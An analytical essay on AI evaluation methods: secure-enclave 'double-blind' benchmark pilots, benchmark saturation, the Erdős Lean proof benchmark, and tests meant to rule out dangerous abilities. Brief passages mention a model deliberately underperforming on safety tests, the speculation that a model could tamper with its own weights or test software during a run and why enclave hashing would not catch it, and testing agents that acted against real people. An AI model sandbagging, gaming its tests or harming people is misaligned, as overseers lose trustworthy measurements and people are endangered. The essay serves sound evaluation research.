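The software itself also has to be secure. If the operating system allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in and change the program after the enclave had issued its report. So the enclave needs a modified operating system with no remote login, keyboard or screen.

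### Approving code that neither side can fully read

These measures protect one user from the cloud provider, but a private benchmark involves two users who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues use a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires could agree on a short public program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each would check the attestation report to confirm that the enclave was running this program, then send in a number.

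The puzzle is easy because both millionaires can read the whole program. In a model test, the developer's code for running the model contains trade secrets, and the evaluator may want to hide how it grades the answers. If each side hides its code, neither can be sure that the other's program won't leak its secrets.

The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code but restricts what the hidden parts can do. Even a secret model consists of elementary operations from public software libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only operations on an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. The evaluator can then approve code it can't read, because that code can't send the problems anywhere.

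A complete test has seven steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test and prepare the model, the problems and their code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that side the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
3. Each side requests an attestation report and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they can exchange fake versions of the model and problems to develop the code with.
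5. Each side uploads its real code and its model or problems through an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, with any hidden parts blacked out, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should receive it. It then shuts down.

It matters who receives the official result in the last step, because the restrictions on hidden code don't cover that result. If it contained the model's full answers and went to the developer, the developer could work out many of the questions.

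### The 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in this way. The test ran in Google's own cloud on a machine with Intel's memory encryption and a single Nvidia H100 chip. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that handles uploads and approvals.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, ran the first of two tests. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second, using its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

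AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark with over 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, according to its holder, MLCommons. The prompts AVERI used came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AILuminate normally uses a group of AI models to grade the answers, but in the pilot AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff graded them outside the enclave. Only the model being tested ran on secret material inside the enclave.

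The partners did not publish a score. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Trask and colleagues don't state how many prompts AVERI used. The public learned that the procedure can work, but not how safe the model is. All the evidence comes from the participants, since half of the technical report's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation and the rest belong to the other partners. MINT Research also reports that AVERI took no payment, although AVERI's policy allows it to accept API credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

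Trask and colleagues say the computing overhead is under 5%, but they take this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and report no measurement from the pilot. The figure is credible because Rajore and colleagues measured an overhead of about 1% for Llama 2 7B on the same type of chip.

Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs. A small 2024 trial, described by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, had already given some evidence of this. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that went on moving the files and running the model. Real secrets would need much longer reviews. The evaluators could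 also see the model's whole architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would be unacceptable to most developers today.

### How far the pilot still relied on Google

The usual security argument for enclaves is that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to read the data, and that they have little reason to. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, so the cloud provider had the most to gain from reading the prompts.

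Google would still have needed help from a chip maker if everything else had followed the design, but Trask and colleagues disclose three exceptions:

- Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much work. AVERI could not inspect all of it, and syft-restrict could not restrict all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- The source code of the enclave's operating system is public and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build includes a private signing key. Nobody outside Google can rebuild it exactly and compare the hashes.
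- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The last exception seems the most serious, because an evaluator who relies on Google's signature has to trust Google's word that the machine is a genuine enclave. In principle, Google could have signed a false report without anyone's help.

In the pilot described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google could probably have seen the evaluator's test prompts only by deliberately subverting its own security systems. The paper's claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore too strong. The pilot still protected the prompts much better than an ordinary test through an API, where a mistake in a logging system is enough to leak them.

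The 2024 trial was better in one respect, because it ran on Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft was neither the developer nor the evaluator. Google could run a future test on a competitor's cloud, but it would have to send its weights there and rely on the enclave to protect them, as AVERI relied on it to protect the prompts. In the pilot, the weights never left Google's cloud, so Google took much less risk than the evaluators did.

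Enclaves also have a history of security flaws. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour, such as its timing, and others that manipulate its memory. Users can refuse an enclave whose report shows a version with a known flaw, but this doesn't help if an attacker has already copied the problems. The paper suggests running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which one to believe. This makes the result more trustworthy, but it also puts the problems at greater risk, because a flaw in any of the enclaves could leak them.

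### What an enclave can't show about a score

Even an enclave that works perfectly will give wrong grades if the answer key is wrong. Secrecy may make such errors harder to find, because a developer that can't read the problems can't dispute a grade. OpenAI found many of the faults in the programming test SWE-bench Verified by examining tasks that its own model had failed.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss a related objection, that developers could help evaluators if they knew what the evaluators were doing. Anthropic once said that it could have made an outside evaluation of its model more effective if it had known more about the methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can achieve much of this by giving evaluators more access and information, and that independence is worth some duplicated effort. This answers the objection when experts are probing a model, but not when a benchmark's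 answer key contains errors. Developers can't report errors in problems they can't see, so an outside auditor would have to check the problems instead.

An enclave also can't undo earlier leaks. AILuminate's reserve prompts were a good choice because no model had processed them. FrontierMath would benefit less, because nearly all of its problems have already reached OpenAI's servers. An enclave could still keep the benchmark from Google and Anthropic when Epoch tests their models, and it would be most useful for new problems that nobody has run on a model yet.

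The pilot also didn't prove that the model in the enclave was the one Google offers to the public. Google streamed the weights into the enclave during setup, and Trask and colleagues describe no way for customers to compare them with the weights behind Google's API. Bucknall and colleagues worry that a developer could submit a cautious version for a safety test and sell a more useful one. For a mathematics test, a developer might be tempted to submit a stronger or more expensive version than the one it sells.

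Schnabl and colleagues have designed a way to close this gap. Their enclave hashes the weights and publishes a signed statement linking the hash to the test and the score. When customers later use the model, it runs in another enclave, which starts only if the weights have the same hash. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the tested model produced it.

This would require the developer to serve its customers from enclaves as well, and the prototype was far from practical. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors, because the enclaves it used don't support graphics chips:

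| | Compressed model in the enclave | Uncompressed model on a graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.8 tokens a second | 202 tokens a second |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on 500 MMLU questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but that figure is for ordinary processors without the enclave. With the enclave, these prices work out to 48 times. Measurements by Rajore and colleagues suggest that an enclave on a modern graphics chip should remove most of the extra cost.

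A developer whose model is too large for the enclave can have a compressed version tested instead, with a signed proof that it came from the full model. Schnabl and colleagues treat this test as a valid approximation for the full model. But the two setups here differed by 7.5 points, about 2.4 times the standard error of the gap, so the compressed version's score can't simply be taken as the full model's score. Some of the gap may come from a difference in how much text each setup could handle.

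An easier check would be to run some public problems twice, once in the enclave and once through the normal API. MLCommons has published 1,200 sample prompts from AILuminate that would be suitable. If the model refused far more harmful requests in the enclave than through the API, the evaluator would suspect that the two were running different models. Similar results would rule out only large differences, and the API may add filters that aren't part of the model.

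A published fingerprint can't show that the holder used the file in a particular run. Rajore and colleagues note that an enclave can check the problems against the fingerprint before it runs them. An auditor could then approve a benchmark once, and readers would know that later scores came from the same version. Without an enclave, the holder would need a zero-knowledge proof, which is much slower.

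The pilot's procedure doesn't prevent a developer from testing ten versions of a model and announcing only the best result. Schnabl and colleagues' public register of signed results would help, as long as neither side could leave out a run.

A developer could also train a model to do badly on purpose, so that it seems less dangerous than it is. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Special hardware might be able to verify that no such training took place, but that is hard to do without exposing the developer's secrets. The problem matters less for FrontierMath, where developers want high scores.

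### Whether the test was double-blind

The name "double-blind" is misleading, and "mutual privacy", the term Bucknall and colleagues use, is more accurate. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the researchers who assess them know who received the real treatment. In the pilot, AVERI's staff knew they were grading Gemini's answers, and Google knew who was testing its model and roughly what the prompts were about. The pilot hid only the model itself from AVERI and the exact prompts from Google.

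The distinction matters when people grade the answers, because they may be kinder or harsher to a company they have an opinion about. An evaluator could fix this by testing several models in enclaves and removing the models' names before grading.

The partners also describe the model as "frontier class" and the test as a world first. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the cheapest and fastest model in its family, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that it already had a successor in March, five months before the announcement. The claim to be first is more reasonable. The 2024 trial used the same approach, but its model and data were public, so neither side risked exposing secrets.

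### Larger models and agents

The H100 chip in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 such chips just to hold its weights. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and the enclave would have to encrypt that data too. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet support several chips working together, though the company had suggested that its next generation would. Trask and colleagues say their next step is encrypted clusters of H100 and newer B200 chips.

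Clusters create new ways for secrets to leak. According to the account of the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a model works. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave-based computing, says that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive. The pilot already lets anyone infer that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite probably fits into 80 gigabytes.

Petrie and colleagues propose stronger hardware, in which a tamper-proof case encloses the AI chip and a second processor that checks what the chip does. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its keys. This would help when the data centre's owner is also the suspect, as in the pilot, but the design still needs much research.

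Models that use tools raise a different problem, because they write new programs during the test and neither side can approve those in advance. FrontierMath, for example, lets models run Python code. The enclave would need a sealed area where this code could run without access to the network, the weights or the answer key. That seems feasible for FrontierMath, whose calculations don't need the internet. A test that includes web search is harder to run in an enclave, because the queries have to leave it. The evaluator could load a fixed collection of documents instead, but this would change what the test measures.

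Isaac and colleagues expect these methods to be most valuable for cybersecurity and government tests, which often use agents and carry risks beyond leaked questions. AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the British institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents with internet access acted against real people. Before resuming, it tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring the tests in real time. An enclave would help control internet access because it already blocks most connections, but it would make monitoring harder. The developer can't watch the tests without seeing the problems. The evaluator would need either an automatic monitor inside the enclave or an encrypted copy of everything the agent does, and the developer would have to approve either one.

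Trask and colleagues speculate that the enclave could provide some protection because, if a model tried to change its weights or the test software, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. This doesn't follow from the mechanism they describe, in which the enclave hashes each layer as it loads. Their example of an administrator who logs in and changes the program after the report shows that later changes can go unnoticed. To catch a model that tampers with its own test, the software would have to keep checking itself during the run and be out of the model's reach.

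## Correcting, publishing or replacing a benchmark near its ceiling

A secure enclave can keep a benchmark's problems secret, but secrecy is of little use once the best models solve nearly all of them. The holder then has four options, which it can combine:

| Option | When it makes sense | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the problems and keep testing | Faults in the test may explain many of the remaining failures | Old models need new scores |
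| Retire the set and publish it | The test no longer separates the best models, or new problems are ready | Nobody can use the problems as a secret test again |
| Keep the set but measure something other than accuracy | Users care about price, reliability or the harness | Repeated runs and a lot of transcript reading |
| Switch to tasks that need no secret answer key | A computer can check a solution without knowing it beforehand | The tasks may be too hard to rank models |

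### Correcting the set and keeping it

Faulty problems can hide large differences between good models. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a cleaned-up version of GSM8k, the public set of school arithmetic problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the cleaned version. Most of Claude's apparent errors on the original were probably due to faults in the test.

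To keep old and new scores comparable, the holder has to regrade the old models' answers or rerun the models, as Epoch AI did after its January 2026 corrections. A rerun may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model.

Version 2 of FrontierMath left 203 of the original 350 problems unchanged. Epoch AI could continue a graph of scores over time by comparing old and new models on those problems alone, using the answers it already has instead of running the models again. The standard error would be about 30% larger than on the full set, and the old answers would still come from runs with lower token limits.

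Correcting a test doesn't make it harder and usually raises scores. Version 2 made Tier 4 scores more believable, but GPT-6 Astra still came within one problem of a perfect score a few months later.

### Publishing a retired set

When a holder publishes a set, outsiders can check the answer key and regrade old answers. The problems will then reach the training data of later models, which ends their use as a secret test. That loss is small if the test no longer separates the best models. The holder may also need someone else's consent to publish. Epoch, for example, would have to ask OpenAI before publishing the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI owns.

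First Proof avoids the loss by writing new problems for every batch, so it can publish the old ones as soon as a test is over. The best system solved six or seven of the ten problems in the June 2026 batch (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). In October, First Proof reported a best result of nine and planned another batch for January 2027. But each batch has only ten problems, and the October ones may have been easier, so the rise is weak evidence of progress. Grading also takes a lot of expert time. Thirty experts met for two days to judge the October solutions. A model released after a batch is published has to wait for the next one to get a fair test.

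Holders of safety tests have more reason to keep old problems secret. Cruz and Aji point out that tests of security weaknesses can help attackers, and suggest publishing such problems late or with parts removed. Gray Swan publishes the scores from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of 17 tests of harmful capabilities, safeguards and the behaviour of AI agents, but keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

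### A sealed exam with everything published afterwards

Cruz and Aji want to make publication part of the plan from the start. They propose an "LLM Olympiad", modelled on the school olympiads in which contestants know the rules but not the problems:

1. The organisers publicly ask for difficult tasks. People who contribute tasks can't enter models in the same round, unless strict rules keep them away from the sealed material.
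2. A small committee picks the tasks, checks them for loopholes and overlap with existing material, and seals them. It publishes a hash of the encrypted file.
3. The organisers publish the budgets, answer formats and scoring rules, but not even the types of task.
4. Developers freeze their entries before they see any tasks. They hand over a model that the organisers can run, or commit to a fixed version behind an API.
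5. The organisers run all entries with one harness.
6. They publish the results, and two to four weeks later the tasks, the scoring code and the harness. A record of each run lists the version, settings, failures and exclusions.

Freezing one entry in advance stops a company from trying 27 versions on the test and announcing the best. Publishing the tasks afterward lets outsiders find faulty ones within weeks. If Epoch had done this with FrontierMath, mathematicians could have started looking for errors soon after the first scores in 2024, but Epoch would have needed a new set of research-level problems for every round.

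The guarantees are weakest for the leading commercial models, which people most want to compare. These models would enter through an API, where the organisers can't confirm that the developer kept its promise not to change anything. The organisers could repeat some questions to look for signs of changes. But Cruz and Aji concede that committing to a version and fixing the testing period can't reveal hidden tools or requests secretly routed elsewhere. They would rank such entries separately and release only summary logs for them.

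A small event could also favour models that suit the chosen tasks. The proposed pilot has 5 to 10 tasks with 100 to 500 questions each. A thousand questions of the same type measure one skill precisely but give little information about others, so Cruz and Aji recommend reporting each task separately. Nobody had run such an Olympiad when they proposed it.

### Using a saturated set to measure something else

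In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to "retire-and-replace", the habit of dropping a test once its accuracy scores level off. Their example is CORE-Bench Hard, a public set of 45 tasks. Each task provides the code and data behind a scientific paper, and the model has to get the code running and answer questions about the results.

Nadgir and colleagues first looked for flaws that weaker models had never got far enough to expose. Language models flagged suspicious transcripts, and the researchers inspected them. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, where a model could, for example, read the answer from an existing file instead of running the code. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports similar shortcuts in the easier versions of CORE-Bench, and questions that failed to specify how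 many digits an answer needed. Nadgir and colleagues repaired or removed the flawed tasks and added ten new ones to produce the 39-task CORE-Bench v1.1.

Accuracy was still saturated. One combination of model and harness solved all 39 tasks, and five others solved 38. But the choice of harness made a large difference:

| Model | Developer's own harness | CORE-Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 51.3% | 84.6% |
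| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 100% | 82.1% |

The models' reasoning settings also varied between some of these runs, which may explain part of the difference. Still, Opus 4.6 got its best score with CORE-Agent and GPT-5.4 got its worst, so a leaderboard that used only one harness could have put either model ahead. Runs with equal scores can also fail on different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 tasks with CORE-Agent and 32 with OpenCode, but it solved 12 tasks in only one of the two runs and failed only one task in both.

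Some of the best systems also differed in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both solved 38 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. In First Proof's October batch, GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888.

To measure reliability, Nadgir and colleagues ran five systems another five times each and asked for a confidence rating after every task. The systems passed 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of only 32%. Their ratings were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The underconfidence is clear, but the finding about separating right from wrong answers is based on only about 14 failures per system. More accurate systems also gave more consistent results, partly because a system that almost always succeeds can't vary much.

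Finally, they tested whether an AI agent helps people do this kind of work. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, 25 with an agent and 25 without. The sessions without an agent took 2.1 times as long. The true difference may be larger, because five of them hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with an agent did. The participants knew which condition they were in and had a stake in the study, and nobody checked whether the results were correct. The experiment also used new papers instead of the benchmark's tasks, so it shows what to study after saturation more than how to reuse an old test.

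The holder of a private benchmark could publish costs, failure rates and the spread between repeated runs without revealing any of the test problems. These figures would help someone choose between today's models, but only a harder test would show whether next year's models can solve harder problems.

### Replacing the answer key with a proof checker

FrontierMath Erdős has no answer key to keep secret, because its problems were unsolved when Epoch AI created it. They come from a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, which lists 1,217 problems that Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed. Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Bloom picked 68 of the 652 still unsolved in August 2026 that he thought were both important and difficult. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

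The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It can use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but not the internet. A program called Comparator then checks three things in a separate environment that the model can't reach:

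- The model proved exactly the given statement or its opposite, without changing any definitions.
- The proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
- Every step passes Lean's core checker.

Epoch first ran three systems from OpenAI (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and an early version of GPT-6 Astra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1). Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the others solved none. One of Astra's solutions cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16. Astra's lead isn't statistically significant, since a 2 to 0 split has a p-value of 0.5.

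The score also depends on the budget. Astra disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős had called "perhaps my first serious problem", but the attempt cost $405. Adamczewski and Bloom disclose that it ran past $300 because Astra's prices were not yet public and their software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. They later recalculated the costs and removed this solution from the score. In further attempts with larger budgets and varying setups, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

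A model that can do the mathematics can still score low, because it must also translate its argument into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to a different Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a known result that the proof relied on.

### What still depends on trust

Anyone can download the problems and the harness and recheck a published proof without running the model again. The main limitation is that a computer can't check whether the Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant. Fifty of the 68 statements came from an open library maintained by Google DeepMind. Epoch had AI write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch acknowledges in its announcement that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

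Such errors can be subtle. In an earlier project, an AI agent worked on an Erdős problem, not included in this benchmark, that used the word "density". The agent disproved the claim under one reading of the word and proved it under another, while a third reading remained open. The statements in FrontierMath Erdős are public, so outsiders can find this kind of mistake there, but not in the other FrontierMath tiers.

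The selection also reflects one person's judgement. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of both Erdős and Bloom, and a single new idea might solve several of them. Three of the 68 entries concern the number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each value has its own entry, so a proof of any one would settle all three. The score measures progress on the kinds of problem Erdős liked, which cover a narrower range than research mathematics as a whole.

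### Removing problems after someone solves them

An unsolved problem stops being a fair test once its solution enters the training data. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, according to its web page. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 17 include solutions found outside Epoch's official runs, without the $300 limit, so they are not a benchmark score. They show that a test without a secret answer key can also be used up quickly.

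Epoch plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends, and to compare all models on the rest. None of the models it had evaluated by that date had a published cutoff later than June 2026, so it hadn't yet needed to leave out any problems.

This rule will favour newer models. Suppose a future model's training data includes all 17 solutions. The comparison would then use the other 51 problems, and Astra's score would fall from 2 out of 68 to 0 out of 51, because both problems it solved would be excluded. The new model couldn't score lower than Astra. As a partial remedy, Epoch suggests continuing to test new models on the solved problems. If a new model fails a problem that an older model solved, that is evidence against the new model, since it may even have seen the answer.

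The rule also relies on developers to report their training cutoffs honestly. A company that solves a problem privately could train its next model on the proof before anyone else knew of it, and Epoch couldn't filter that problem out in time.

### Other benchmarks of unsolved problems

Adamczewski and Bloom compare their approach with several others:

| Benchmark | Number of problems | How a computer checks a solution | Main weakness |
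|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath | 101 | Compares a formula with a precise numerical value, or tests an object such as a graph | A formula can pass without being proved |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 | Runs a program written for that problem | Perhaps 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind |
| OEIS Open | 492 | Checks a Lean proof | The problems are of uncertain importance |
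| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | Checks a Lean proof | A model may solve a problem but fail to write it in Lean |

The 10–40% estimate would put the ceiling for FrontierMath: Open Problems between 60% and 90%. The benchmark's checking programs can also be wrong, and in July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because the programs might have missed correct solutions. FrontierMath Erdős has fewer impossible tasks because a model can get credit for disproving a false conjecture. A few of its conjectures could still be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, so nobody knows whether its ceiling is 100%.

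### When a test is supposed to rule out a dangerous ability

Saturation is a bigger problem when a developer uses a test to show that a model is not dangerous. The tasks in such a test are usually easier than the dangerous activity itself, so a model that fails them almost certainly lacks the ability to carry out that activity. If a model solves them all, the developer can't tell from the test whether it has the dangerous ability.

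Anthropic described this problem in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could do the entire job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic could easily rule this out for models that scored below certain levels on its benchmarks, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels, so the company relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future harnesses, although some thought it might already be able to with a sufficiently powerful one. An experimental harness had more than doubled the model's performance on one of the tests.

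An employee survey is much weaker evidence than a model failing a test, particularly when the employer wants to release the model. Anthropic partly avoided relying on the survey by writing the sabotage risk report it would have had to write if the model had crossed the threshold. That seems the right response when a test can no longer rule out an ability.

Anthropic wrote that, for hacking, "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, at least once in 30 attempts. Counting any success in 30 attempts is a reasonable way to look for danger, since an attacker can try repeatedly. But Opus 4.6 scored 66% on another test, CyberGym, in a single attempt. Unless about a third of CyberGym's tasks were faulty, that test could still measure improvement.

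In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model saturated many of its most objective tests. That left trends in past performance, which Anthropic called noisy, and the opinions of internal users, which it called "inherently subjective". It still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. By September, the evidence in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 included whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's own development. A measure like this has no maximum score, but it can detect the ability only after the model has begun to have an effect.

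A saturated test can also hide a sudden increase in danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the hacking benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum scores. The April version of Mythos was much better at developing attacks, but those scores barely showed it and newer, harder tests did. Some of the confusion also arose because certain results came from an earlier version of Mythos that really was close to GPT-5.5.

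Trials with people can remain informative for longer than benchmarks. In a biology trial, participants who used Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than those who used its predecessor, and their plans still contained errors serious enough that the plans would fail. But these trials are slow, so a developer that doesn't prepare harder tests before the old ones saturate will have to decide on a release without harder tests.

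Faulty problems are also more harmful in tests for dangerous abilities. A wrong answer key can make a model look less capable than it is. On FrontierMath, that gives the model's developer good reason to complain. On a test for a dangerous ability, it makes the model look safer, so the developer has little reason to look for the mistake.
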